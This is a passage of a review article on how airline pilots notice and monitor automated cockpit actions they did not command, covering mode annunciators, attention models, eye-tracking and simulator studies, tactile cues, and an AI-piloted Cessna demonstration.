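# Human-autonomy teaming in the cockpit: how pilots monitor automated actions they did not start

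## What the automation does on its own, and what the pilot must watch

Human-autonomy teaming is a design approach that treats advanced automation as a partner that shares goals, information and tasks with its operators. In aviation, it responds to an older problem in airliner cockpits, where two pilots supervise equipment that flies most of the route, and much of what it does happens without a command from either of them at that moment. Such an event is an unrequested action, even if a pilot armed or started the function earlier. The pilots are still responsible for the result, and they have to notice the action, understand it and occasionally reverse it. Evidence of how well people do this comes from simulators, laboratories and accident investigations, and many participants in the experiments were students or cadets, not working airline crews.

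### One ordinary flight

As the engines start on a short Airbus A320 flight, their generators automatically take over the electrical load from the small auxiliary engine in the tail. Shortly after take-off, the guidance changes from climbing at a fixed speed to accelerating. Above 10,000 feet, where a common speed limit ends, the target speed increases. Near the altitude the controller assigned, the aircraft lowers its nose and reduces thrust. On the approach, it turns by itself onto the radio beam that leads to the runway. At touchdown, panels rise from the wings to reduce lift, and the brakes come on.

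No pilot commanded any of these changes at the moment it happened. The crew had prepared most of them by entering a route, turning a knob or setting a lever, in some cases an hour earlier.

Two pilots watch the automation. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches, cross-checks and handles other tasks such as the radio. One of them, normally the captain, is the pilot in command and has the final say whether flying or monitoring.

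The autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle (autothrust on Airbus aircraft) sets engine power. Both can take their targets from the flight management computer, which stores the route and calculates speeds and altitudes along it. Each operates in a mode, such as holding an altitude or a speed. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows which modes are active and which are armed to engage next. A central alerting system collects fault reports from around the aircraft, ranks them by urgency and presents them as messages, lights and sounds.

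Pilots can monitor most of this equipment without reading exact values. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots with a fighter background and one a former airline pilot. One said he checks whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green band rather than reading the number, and expects a warning if it leaves the band. This works for quantities with a normal range, but a mode such as "hold this altitude" has none. Whether the mode is right depends on what the crew means to do next, and no indicator turns amber when the autopilot correctly follows an instruction the crew has since forgotten.

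### How unrequested actions begin

Pilots arm some automated actions in advance, and the automation later starts them on its own. Altitude capture on the A320 is a common example. During a simple climb, the autothrust holds a fixed climb power while the autopilot controls speed with pitch, lowering the nose to speed up and raising it to slow down. The autopilot starts to level off some way below the altitude the pilot selected, at a point that depends on the rate of climb. It then uses pitch to control altitude, while the autothrust adjusts engine power to hold the speed. On the annunciator, the thrust entry changes from THR CLB to SPEED as the vertical entry changes from OP CLB to ALT*. The vertical entry then changes to ALT once the aircraft is level.

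In an automated sequence, such as the new automatic take-off, a pilot starts the sequence and the machine carries out the steps. DeGeurin (2026), in *World's first commercial airplane gets OK for auto takeoff*, reported that Brazil's aviation agency had certified an automatic take-off system for the Embraer E195-E2, the first approval of its kind for a commercial aircraft. A pilot still pushes the throttle forward and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway. The software then controls pitch and bank through rotation, when the nose lifts, and through the initial climb. Embraer argues that the added consistency will make take-offs safer and let airlines carry more passengers or fuel from short runways. The certification does not show how well pilots will supervise the manoeuvre. In a conventional take-off, the pilot flying raises the nose and feels the response. With the new system, the pilot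 has to judge within a second or two whether the software is performing the rotation correctly. Checklists that run themselves are also automated sequences, but they are slower.

The automation starts other actions on its own. If an engine-driven generator fails on an A320, the electrical system connects another source to the affected circuits and, if necessary, cuts power to part of the galley. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, which is how a stall begins, a flight-envelope protection called alpha floor commands full thrust regardless of the thrust levers' position. When the F-16 fighter's automatic recovery system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

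The origin of an automated action affects what a pilot can expect. A crew can anticipate an altitude capture because they can see the altimeter approaching the altitude they selected. They also know the order of steps in an automated take-off. A generator failure gives no such warning. These categories can overlap. The speed increase above 10,000 feet comes from a route the crew loaded, but few pilots would say they had armed it.

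### Which part of the work the machine does

How an action starts leaves open how much of the thinking behind it the machine has done. The usual tool for that question is the scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. They divide the work into four stages:

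1. Information acquisition: sensing and gathering data.
2. Information analysis: combining the data, drawing inferences and making predictions.
3. Decision and action selection: choosing among possible responses.
4. Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A low oil pressure alert automates the first two and leaves the choice and the action to the crew. Alpha floor automates all four: sensors measure the angle of the wing to the air, a computer compares it with a threshold, full thrust is the only available response, and the engines deliver it. The generator changeover is also fully automated. In altitude capture, the pilot has already made the most important decision, which altitude to fly to, and the automation calculates when to begin levelling off and then does it.

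Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A pilot who selects an action has usually already gathered and interpreted the evidence for it. When the automation selects the action, the pilot has to do this separately, often afterwards.

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, gave the standard account of such understanding. Her definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. In the altitude capture, perception is seeing ALT* appear. Comprehension is knowing that the engines now hold the speed. Projection is foreseeing where the aircraft will level off and knowing whether the controller cleared it to that altitude. A pilot can reach the first two levels without the third. Under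 alpha floor, for example, a pilot may hear the engines surge and understand that the aircraft was too slow, but not foresee that the thrust will stay at maximum after the danger has passed, until somebody disconnects the autothrust.

Automated actions also differ in whether they need the pilot's permission. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the pilot objects. Parasuraman and colleagues give a finer scale of ten levels for the decision stage, from no assistance to a computer that acts and ignores the human. Consent is level five. At level six the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at level seven the computer acts first and then informs the human. Several of the cockpit examples are near level seven, where objecting mostly means undoing the action later.

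| Unrequested action | What starts it | What the pilot has decided | When the pilot can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude capture (A320) | Approach to a selected altitude | The altitude | Any time before or during the capture |
| Automated take-off (E195-E2) | Pilot starts the take-off | To take off | During the manoeuvre, with little time |
| Generator changeover (A320) | A failure | Nothing | Afterwards |
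| Alpha floor (A320) | Too steep an angle to the air | Nothing | Afterwards |
| Ground-collision recovery (F-16) | A predicted impact | Nothing | During or after the manoeuvre |

If the automation needed the pilot's approval for every action, this table would be empty, since approving an action at the time is a way of commanding it. One of the four pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything automatically, so that he could intervene. Another had opposed engineers who proposed to stop an aircraft from entering a forbidden area. He told them that an alert was fine, but that the mission might lie inside that area. The interviews show that some pilots want this control because they carry the responsibility, but not that pilots who give consent catch more errors. Consent also takes time. The F-16 system exists for the moments when the pilot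 is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, so a request for approval would defeat its purpose.

### What "teaming" adds, and who objects

Up to this point, the automation acts and the pilot supervises. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University, proposes a different relationship. It builds on crew resource management, the training that airlines developed after a series of accidents caused by crew failures, which teaches pilots to speak up, share information and watch one another's work. The paper argues that automation is now capable enough to be included in these practices. It adopts a definition of a human-autonomy team that requires interdependence, meaning that humans and automated systems must collaborate and coordinate to complete the task.

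The proposal's two main additions are two-way communication and working agreements. A conventional alert goes from machine to pilot. In a team, the pilot can also give the machine information it has no sensor for, such as which airport has a good hospital nearby when a passenger falls ill, and can ask why it recommends a given diversion. A working agreement is a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities settled in advance. It might let the automation follow a route on its own authority unless it detects a hazard, in which case it needs the pilot's consent to proceed. In the terms used above, the automation works by exception in routine conditions and by consent in doubtful ones, and the agreement records the boundary so that both pilots can learn it.

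With teaming, the automation would also monitor the pilots, and it could take new actions they did not request. Shively and colleagues describe automation that tracks whether pilots complete tasks on time, measures heart rate or gaze, takes over work when the load is high and, in extreme cases such as incapacitation, takes control of the aircraft. They recognize that if the automation reassigns a task because it has sensed high workload, the pilot has to learn of the change just when another message is least welcome. They suggest that pilots could trigger the reassignment themselves, by voice or a button, which moves the design back toward consent. They present these ideas as a proposal with a research agenda, without testing any crews, and they keep the human as pilot in command for the foreseeable future.

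Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, objects to the word "autonomy". At a 2026 forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, she argued that the word implies independence, and that nothing in a tightly coupled airspace is or should be independent (Aerospace America, 2026). No aircraft is cleared for take-off without limits on what it may do next. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes elsewhere. If an aircraft slows without instruction, for example, it alters the spacing behind it, the controller's plan and the work of other crews. Designers who divide tasks between machine and human, then let each proceed alone, leave out the coordination between them, which she considers harder to build.

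Her second argument is legal. US rules hold the pilot in command responsible for the outcome of the flight, however much automation is in use. A pilot can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate the responsibility. The machine therefore acts as designed while the pilot waits for a rare failure, a task people do badly. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly states in its design standard that users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, so designers must give them meaningful tasks. Pritchett adds that most autonomous systems cannot detect when they are reaching their limits and signal for help, which leaves detection entirely to the person watching.

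The complaint has a long history. Charles Billings, who worked at NASA Ames, blamed the main problems of aviation automation on its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity, and he too wanted machines that cooperate with their operators. But he called automation one class of resources among many available to the human, which makes it something the pilot uses rather than a teammate that the pilot relies on for alerts without being asked.

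Pritchett treats teaming as a standard that a system has to meet by announcing what it is doing and why, asking for help at its limits, adapting to changed goals, and explaining its strategy in terms a busy pilot can take in. Shively and colleagues ask for much the same, and the disagreement is over whether to call a system a teammate before it has these abilities. Doing so carries some risk, because a pilot who hears "teammate" may count on a warning that the system has no means of giving. The pilots in Zhang's interviews thought of cockpit AI as a kind of colleague and judged it as one. One had worked with a research prototype that did not think ahead, and said he would throw such a co-pilot off his flight deck. Another pointed out that a captain can talk to a young co-pilot to find out what to expect, and wondered how anyone would do that with a machine.

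### A demonstration flight with an AI-based pilot

CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a more recent example of these distinctions. In May 2026, a reporter who is also a pilot flew over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine aircraft, fitted with a system from the start-up Merlin Labs. The test pilot, Matt Diamond, kept his hands off the controls from the take-off run onward. A language-processing model interpreted spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller, and a synthetic voice answered over the radio. Diamond said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course. Later it descended toward the runway and corrected for a slight crosswind until touchdown.

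The turn is management by consent, so by definition it does not count as an unrequested action. But the pilot's work before consenting has changed. With a conventional autopilot, the pilot hears the controller's instruction, understands it and dials in the heading, and so has completed the first two stages of the work before commanding the turn. In the Caravan, the system processed and interpreted the instruction. If it had mistaken "two one zero" for "two seven zero", only a pilot who had listened as closely as with a conventional autopilot would have had the right reason to withhold the word "Authorize". The corrections on final approach are a more familiar kind of unrequested action, since autopilots have landed airliners for decades.

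Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told CNN that the newer systems are designed to handle a broader range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation. This is their appeal, but it may also make them harder to watch. A pilot can learn what conditions trigger an altitude capture, but a system that responds to many more situations gives the pilot fewer such rules to learn. The demonstration cannot show whether this is true, because it was one flight in an aircraft registered as experimental, with a simulated controller and a test pilot who knew what to expect, and CNN reports no error for him to catch. The field is also moving quickly. As recently as November 2024, the trade publication AIN (2024) wrote that Merlin's aircraft, like those of its competitors, relied on improved autopilots and remote piloting, and that AI was not yet piloting anything.

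Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, justifies the effort by claiming that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents. Pritchett answered this kind of argument by saying that pilots are involved in all accidents because they are on board trying to fix things. By her figures, something technical malfunctions on roughly a fifth of normal commercial flights, and crews usually deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave those flights out, so they can't show how many accidents a machine would prevent unless somebody also counts the accidents that pilots prevent now and how many of those the machine would miss.

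Merlin Labs does not propose to remove airline pilots soon. Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot free passenger flights* (2026) describes a path in which the system first works beside the pilots, taking on workload and acting as a constant cross-check. Reduced-crew operation follows, with one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. The Air Line Pilots Association, the union of more than 79,000 North American pilots, insists on two pilots. A second pilot who heard the same clearance can object when the captain authorises a wrong turn proposed by the system, but with only one pilot, that check would fall to the system itself.

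## How a pilot notices that the automation has acted

A crew must notice an unrequested action before it can check, understand or reverse it, and crews often fail to notice. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, cite Jones and Endsley's 1996 finding that most breakdowns of situation awareness in aviation were failures of perception rather than of comprehension or projection. In one accident they mention, an airliner flew into the Florida Everglades after its autopilot disengaged unintentionally and the crew missed a low-altitude alert.

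### A word and a box

A pilot who looks at the flight mode annunciator on an A320 can see that an altitude capture is coming before it starts. According to FlyByWire Simulations' *Flight Mode Annunciator*, which documents a simulated version of the aircraft, armed modes appear in cyan and active modes in green. During the climb, ALT is shown in cyan. When the capture starts, ALT* appears in green, with a white box around it for the first ten seconds.

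Boeing's arrangement is similar. Flaps 2 Approach's *B737-800 NG Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, a page for people who build home simulators, describes a green rectangle that appears around the changed mode, also for ten seconds, a figure it takes from the Boeing manual. Some avionics suites show the rectangle for only two seconds, according to the page, but given the site's readers, these are probably simulator software rather than airliner equipment. Neither source is a manufacturer's own manual, but they agree on ten seconds.

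The box on the annunciator lasts ten seconds and helps only a pilot who looks at it in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot glances at the annunciator at random moments, once every 30 seconds on average. The probability of missing the box is then e^(-10/30), or about 72 percent. If the box lasted two seconds, the probability would be about 94 percent. To catch a ten-second box nine times out of ten, the pilot would have to look every 4.3 seconds on average, which would leave little time for anything else.

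A pilot who misses the box around a new word on the annunciator can still notice the change, because the word stays after the box disappears. But nothing then marks the word as new, so the pilot has to remember what the annunciator showed before or know what it should show now.

Pilots also time their glances partly by what they expect to happen. A pilot who watches the altimeter pass through the last thousand feet before the assigned altitude knows that ALT* is due and can look for it at about the right time, and so will miss far fewer boxes than in the illustration. If the automation drops out of a mode in the middle of a long descent, the pilot has no such reason to look, and the ten seconds may easily pass during a radio call.

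### What draws the eyes

Christopher Wickens, one of the three authors of the four-stage scheme for dividing work between people and machines, developed a model of this difference with several colleagues. Its name, SEEV, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into MIDAS, NASA software that simulates a person working in a cockpit. They print it as follows:

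`P(AOI) = s*S – ef*EF + ex*EX + v*V`

P(AOI) is the probability that the pilot looks at a given area of interest, such as the annunciator or the front window. The capital letters describe the area and what happens there, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property influences the pilot. Effort has a minus sign because having to move the eyes and head makes the pilot less likely to look. The scoring rules below come from MIDAS, and the last column applies them to a mode change the pilot did not expect.

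| Term | How MIDAS scores it | An unexpected mode change |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | 1 for a change without added brightness, 2 with added brightness, 3 if position changes too, 4 for flashing | About 2: a new word and a steady box |
| Effort (EF) | Angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to 1 | 0.06 from an instrument 5 degrees away, 0.67 from a chart 60 degrees to the side |
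| Expectancy (EX) | 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, according to how often the area changes | 0 |
| Value (V) | Importance of each current task times the area's relevance to it, added up | Low, unless checking the automation counts as a task |

Since salience can reach 4, the sum can exceed one. It works better as a score for comparing areas than as a literal probability.

Two mode changes can show the same word in the same box, at the same distance from the pilot's gaze, and differ only in expectancy. Expectancy is 1 for an altitude capture that the pilot is waiting for and 0 for a change that the pilot does not expect. The salience, effort and value terms are identical, so the two scores differ by exactly the weight *ex*.

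Expectancy in the model stands for the rate at which an area changes. Gore and colleagues give the example of a light aircraft in turbulence, where the horizon line moves constantly and the pilot watches it closely. In a steady descent the altimeter moves at a constant rate, so it is predictable and scores zero. A mode annunciator may not change for long stretches of cruise. A pilot who learns this from experience will look at it less, which is sensible but means that few glances will coincide with a rare change. To account for a capture that the pilot has armed, an analyst can raise the expectancy for that phase of flight or procedure.

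Value depends on what the pilot is trying to do. In one worked example, Gore and colleagues give avoiding a collision a weight of 0.8 and maintaining speed and heading 0.2, which results in a value of 0.5 for the front window and 0.08 for the main flight display. The annunciator would have a high value if the pilot's task were to verify what the autopilot is doing, but not if the pilot believed the autopilot had taken over that task, even if the annunciator were clearly drawn.

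### From scanning to noticing

SEEV predicts where people look during routine work. An extension, N-SEEV, predicts whether they will notice an event. The simulated eye first moves around the cockpit according to the four SEEV factors. Then an event appears, with its own salience, expectancy and value. The farther the eye is from the event at that moment, the longer it takes to reach it. Running the simulation many times gives a spread of noticing times. The modellers count the event as missed if the eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds, which is 15 fixations (brief stops of the eyes on one spot) at the assumed rate of two a second.

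The 7.5 seconds came from an experiment on mode displays by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), which tested how well people notice simulated annunciator changes when the clutter, the display layout and the salience of the change vary. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports correlations above 0.95 between the N-SEEV model and the results, for both noticing time and accuracy. Wickens and colleagues ran N-SEEV repeatedly to find the settings that best matched those data, so the correlations show only that the model can be made to fit them. The modellers also describe the experiment as lower in fidelity. The correlation of 0.85 between SEEV and the distribution of pilots' attention in a realistic Boeing 747 simulator is more informative about cockpits, though it concerns routine scanning and not noticing.

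In *Identifying Black Swans*, Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in which pilots flying realistic simulators met other kinds of surprises, such as an aircraft on the runway, a warning light or a severe-weather alert. They called the first surprise in an experiment a black swan and any later one a gray swan, reasoning that a pilot who has met one failure knows another is possible. Pilots missed 32 percent of the events across all conditions.

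| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first surprise | Missed when it followed an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Expectancy had a large effect on whether pilots noticed events outside the window, but no effect for events inside the cockpit, where the mode annunciator is. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that the studies they were comparing also differed in other ways. The result does not refute the idea that pilots notice mode changes more often when they expect them. Even in the "gray swan" events, pilots knew only that something might fail, whereas a pilot waiting for ALT* knows what will happen and when. These results suggest that a general warning to stay alert for surprises may not do much to help pilots notice events on the instrument panel.

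The miss rate also fell from 47 percent in cruise to 39 percent on approach and 20 percent during taxi. The researchers think that pilots are more vigilant near an airport, where they expect more to happen. (The rate for departures was 50 percent, but it came from a single study of eight pilots.)

Wickens and colleagues then used N-SEEV to predict the miss rates in six conditions from this collection. The predictions correlated with the observed rates at 0.73, and all fell within 14 percentage points of them. With only six conditions, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The 7.5-second limit wasn't independent of the test, since the researchers say it also gave the best match to the pooled data. The model's largest error was too optimistic, as the observed difference between first and later surprises outside the window was 2.7 times the predicted one. One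 reason the researchers offer is that some studies of first surprises used a display that draws the route as a tunnel and keeps the pilot looking inside the cockpit. Another is that an event nobody has thought of may differ in kind from one that only seems unlikely, so setting expectancy to zero doesn't capture it.

For a mode change that the crew did not foresee, the model is more reliable at predicting whether a factor makes the change easier or harder to notice than at predicting the miss rate. The change will be harder to notice if the pilot is looking far to the side, if other displays change more often, or if the current task doesn't depend on the mode. Extra work also makes a miss more likely. In simulations, a pilot who had to monitor a traffic display missed 52 percent of wholly unexpected events outside the window, and 83 percent when also dealing with an engine failure. Both runs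 assumed a single pilot, with no other crew member to notice what that pilot missed.

### What eye-tracking recorded in the cockpit

Nadine Sarter, Randy Mumaw and Wickens published the most direct evidence on modes in 2007. Mumaw had described the method in *What's it doing now?* (2000), a talk he gave while working on human factors at Boeing. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system recorded where they looked. A controller in another room gave instructions, such as a change of runway, a new altitude restriction and a turn off the programmed route, each of which forced the pilot to set up the automation again. Three times, the experimenters artificially changed an entry on the annunciator, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to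 see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards the pilots took a test of how well they understood the automation.

The pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They frequently missed automatic mode changes and frequently failed to check the annunciator after selecting a mode themselves. Expectancy explains the second failure less well, because a pilot who has just pressed a button knows that the display should change. One possible cause is a concern Mumaw had listed, that pilots select modes on one panel and read the result on another display. A pilot who has pressed the right button may feel no need to look elsewhere for confirmation.

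The participants were experienced airline pilots tested on their own aircraft type, which makes the result stronger than most in this field. But an experimenter acted as the second pilot, so the study measured how well one person monitors rather than how many changes a normal crew would miss.

In an eye-tracking experiment published in 2006, Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker found that pilots relied little on the annunciator to keep track of the autopilot, particularly when they were not expecting a change, and used a variety of other strategies. This finding matters for callouts, in which one pilot announces a mode change aloud so that the other learns of it. A working group advising the FAA notes that both Airbus and Boeing recommend callouts so that no change goes unnoticed. They can serve that purpose only if the pilot checks the annunciator before speaking. A pilot who presses a button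 and calls out the mode it should produce is reporting an intention, which the other pilot may mistake for a reading from the display.

A more recent experiment shows how the autopilot changes where pilots look. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 current Boeing 737 crews. The table gives the average time they spent looking at the primary flight reference, which a pilot uses to fly by hand, and the horizontal situation indicator, which shows the aircraft's position relative to its route.

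| Instrument | Pilot | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary flight reference | Flying | 212.8 s | 47.8 s |
| Primary flight reference | Monitoring | 58.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Horizontal situation indicator | Flying | 18 s | 52.5 s |
| Horizontal situation indicator | Monitoring | 36.4 s | 50.5 s |

With the autopilot off, the two pilots divided the instruments between them to some extent, but with it on, they looked at much the same things for much the same time. Jarvis concludes that both pilots can have the same weakness in monitoring, rather than one covering for the other. The earlier illustration, in which two pilots who each missed the box 72 percent of the time would both miss it only 51 percent of the time, assumes that their glances are independent. If both look at the route at the same moments, the second pilot is less likely to catch what the first misses.

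Pilots watch speed and altitude closely, but a small experiment suggests they can still miss a wrong mode after the aircraft starts to leave its intended path. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested 12 active airline pilots on landing approaches flown in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode, which holds a rate of descent instead, and the aircraft sank steeply below the intended path. Ten of the 12 pilots failed to detect the high descent rate before the aircraft had deviated significantly, even though they had the information on both the instruments and a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's forward view. Twelve pilots and one planted error can't give a reliable rate for airline flying, but ten misses are too many to dismiss,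 especially on an approach, where the aircraft has little height to lose before the pilot notices the mistake.

### Looking at the word and taking it in

Eye-tracking records where pilots look, which can differ from what they take in. In the 747 study, some pilots looked at a mode entry but did not process it deeply enough to see what it meant for the aircraft. (Misunderstanding a mode after seeing it is a separate problem.) *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites that study in arguing more generally that fixation should not be equated with awareness. A pilot may look at an indication without becoming aware of it, or be aware of something without having looked at its indication. For example, a pilot who feels the nose lower near the assigned altitude and sees the climb rate fall has good grounds to believe that the capture has begun, even without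 having looked at the mode indication.

This second possibility makes the glance data less worrying, because Björklund's crews had other ways of following the automation and may have known more about it than their glances at the annunciator suggest. How much more they knew depends on the mode. An altitude capture changes the aircraft's motion within seconds, but other changes have no visible effect at first. If an autothrottle stops holding speed while the speed is correct, for example, a pilot who relies on the aircraft's behaviour learns of the change only once the speed has begun to drift.

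Researchers can narrow the gap by also asking pilots what they noticed and recording their control inputs, which the *Limitations* paper recommends. The 747 experiment combined gaze with performance and the test of understanding, so the researchers could identify a mode that a pilot had looked at but not absorbed. If they had counted only glances, they would have scored the same moment as good monitoring.

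The problem also affects claims for new displays. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) describes a display that draws a green border around the value that a mode change concerns, such as speed or altitude. This design makes sense under the SEEV model because the border surrounds a number that pilots already look at for its importance, so seeing the signal takes less effort. Participants looked at the display more often and rated their workload lower. The paper treats the additional fixations as a sign of better situation awareness, but people may also look more often at something they find distracting or hard to read. Finding out whether pilots with the border catch more wrong modes would require a test like Johnson and Pritchett's, with an error planted for them to find.

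### Signals that do not need a direct look

A pilot can read ALT* only in the centre of the visual field, the small region where the eye resolves fine detail. If the pilot is reading a chart, the annunciator is outside that region, and the letters are illegible until the eyes move. Sarter and her students tried to get around this by using signals that a pilot can notice without looking directly at them.

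Peripheral vision is one such channel. It is poor at reading letters but can detect movement or a change in brightness far from where the pilot is looking. In a simulator study published in 2001, Mark Nikolic and Sarter compared the feedback then in use with two displays designed for peripheral vision, for informing pilots of automation changes that nobody had commanded. Sarter considered the approach a promising remedy for displays that fail to capture attention. However, a cue that stands out on a sparse display may be much less noticeable on a crowded one, and clutter was one of the conditions that Nikolic, Orr and Sarter varied in their later work on annunciator changes.

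Vibration can alert pilots without competing for their visual attention. In a simulator experiment published in 1999, Aaron Sklar and Sarter compared three ways of signalling an uncommanded mode change: a visual cue, a vibration from a small device worn on the arm, and both together. Pilots detected more changes and responded sooner in both conditions with vibration. The vibration did not interfere with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time, and those tasks did not make it less effective. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that, for one kind of event, pilots with the device responded in about two seconds and pilots with only visual cues in about five. For most other events, pilots with the device responded about one second sooner.

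The improvement in detection matters more than the time saved. Noticing an altitude capture one second later does little harm, but a pilot who never notices that the autopilot has left its mode may have no other cue until the flight path goes wrong. In SEEV terms, vibration helps because it is equally strong wherever the pilot is looking, so it can make up for an expectancy of zero.

Pilots sometimes missed the vibration when they were using the arm with the device for something else, such as moving the controls, and Sarter warned that the normal shaking of a flight deck might mask it. Both conditions are likely when a pilot is flying by hand in turbulence. The simulator trials also did not show how pilots would respond after months of wearing a device that vibrated at every routine capture. They might stop paying attention to it, because it would nearly always signal something they expected.

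With a plain buzz, the pilot also has to stop the current task and look to find out what has changed. Hameed, Ferris and colleagues, in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues to Support Task and Interruption*, argue that people need some information about an interruption before they turn to it, so that they can decide whether to turn at all. They studied such cues in a laboratory with thirty participants doing a continuous visual task. On a flight deck, if the cue for a routine altitude capture differed from the cue for an autopilot dropping out of its mode, a pilot could finish reading back a clearance after the first and look up at once after the second.

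## What passive watching does to attention

A conspicuous signal can draw a pilot's eyes to a mode change, but the pilot's state also matters. A pilot who has watched an autopilot for two hours may notice and understand less than one who has been flying. Human-factors researchers describe the worst case as being out of the loop, meaning the operator no longer follows the automation well enough to take over promptly and correctly. In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) list the usual explanations, including falling vigilance and too much trust in reliable equipment. They add the loss of the feeling that one is causing what happens, which few aviation researchers had studied.

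### What a pilot learns from the controls

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether people detect failures better when controlling a system or watching it. Young found in 1969 that watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change in how a system responded. Ephrath found the reverse in a simulated landing. Wickens and Kessel tried to explain the conflict in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (1977) by having five students from basic flight-training courses both control and watch.

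In some trials, students used a stick to make a cursor follow a target along a wandering path on a small screen. In others, an autopilot steered the cursor, with a delay chosen so that its errors were about as large as the student's. Four to six times in each 150-second trial, the computer introduced a failure by changing how the cursor responded. Normally the stick mostly set the cursor's speed, with a weight of 0.3 on acceleration. At a failure, the weight jumped to 0.9, so the stick mostly set acceleration and the cursor became much harder to stop where the student wanted it. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not respond within six seconds, the cursor went back to normal and the failure counted as missed.

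All five students responded faster when they were steering. Wickens and Kessel describe them as only slightly less accurate in that role, using a score that combines detections with false alarms. However, with no other task to do, the students detected an average of 48 percent of failures when steering and 69 percent when monitoring, with similar rates of false alarms. On a flight deck, the better role would depend on the fault. A quick response may be worth more close to the ground, while detecting the fault at all matters more when it develops slowly in cruise.

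Wickens and Kessel attribute both results to the controller's corrections. When the cursor starts to behave abnormally, the person steering corrects it, and the stick movements become faster within a second or two. The person can see the error on the screen and also feel the faster movements through proprioception, the sense of one's own limbs. But the corrections also bring the cursor back toward the target, which leaves less visible evidence that anything is wrong. The detection times fit this account. Controllers made many detections in the first second or two, then made further ones more slowly than monitors did.

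When an autopilot is flying, the pilot no longer feels problems through the controls. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, for example, a pilot flying by hand may have to hold more and more pressure to keep the wings level. An autopilot can make the same correction itself, so the pilot sees only level wings.

The five students had done both jobs, so when they watched the cursor, they could use whatever they had learned by steering it. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens used separate groups, with 18 students in all. This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the monitors, and their lead on a score combining the two measures was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The monitors performed about as well as before, so the larger lead came entirely from the controllers doing better. Kessel and Wickens suspect that the students who alternated between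 roles had carried over a habit of relying on their eyes, and so neglected what they could feel through their hands.

The students then changed roles. Those who had steered for three days were better monitors than students new to the task, while a group that had already monitored for three days showed no such gain. Practice at monitoring helped very little in detecting failures while steering, and that small benefit was gone by the second day. The journal version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), concludes that monitors with manual experience rely on different cues. If this also holds in aircraft, hand-flying practice would make pilots better at watching the autopilot as well as at taking over from it. However, the experiments tested students following a cursor, rather than pilots with thousands of hours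 in the type of aircraft they were monitoring.

The result is better established than the explanation that it comes from the feel of the stick. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes a test in which Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none. They expected the loose stick to make controllers worse at detecting failures, but it did not. People can still sense where their hand is without resistance, so the test does not rule out proprioception. But controllers may gain as much from knowing what they have just commanded. Someone who pushes the stick left knows what the cursor should do next, while a watcher has to infer the command first.

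The lack of that expectation matters most when an autopilot fails without moving the aircraft. Gawron cites a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which pilots monitored automatic approaches. When the autopilot failed by slowly pushing the aircraft off its path, the pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds to detect the rest. When it stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216 and took almost 16 seconds. A pilot flying by hand could hardly miss the second kind of failure, because it would mean letting go of the controls. Pilots missed fewer failures when the researchers added a caution light.

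### Time on watch

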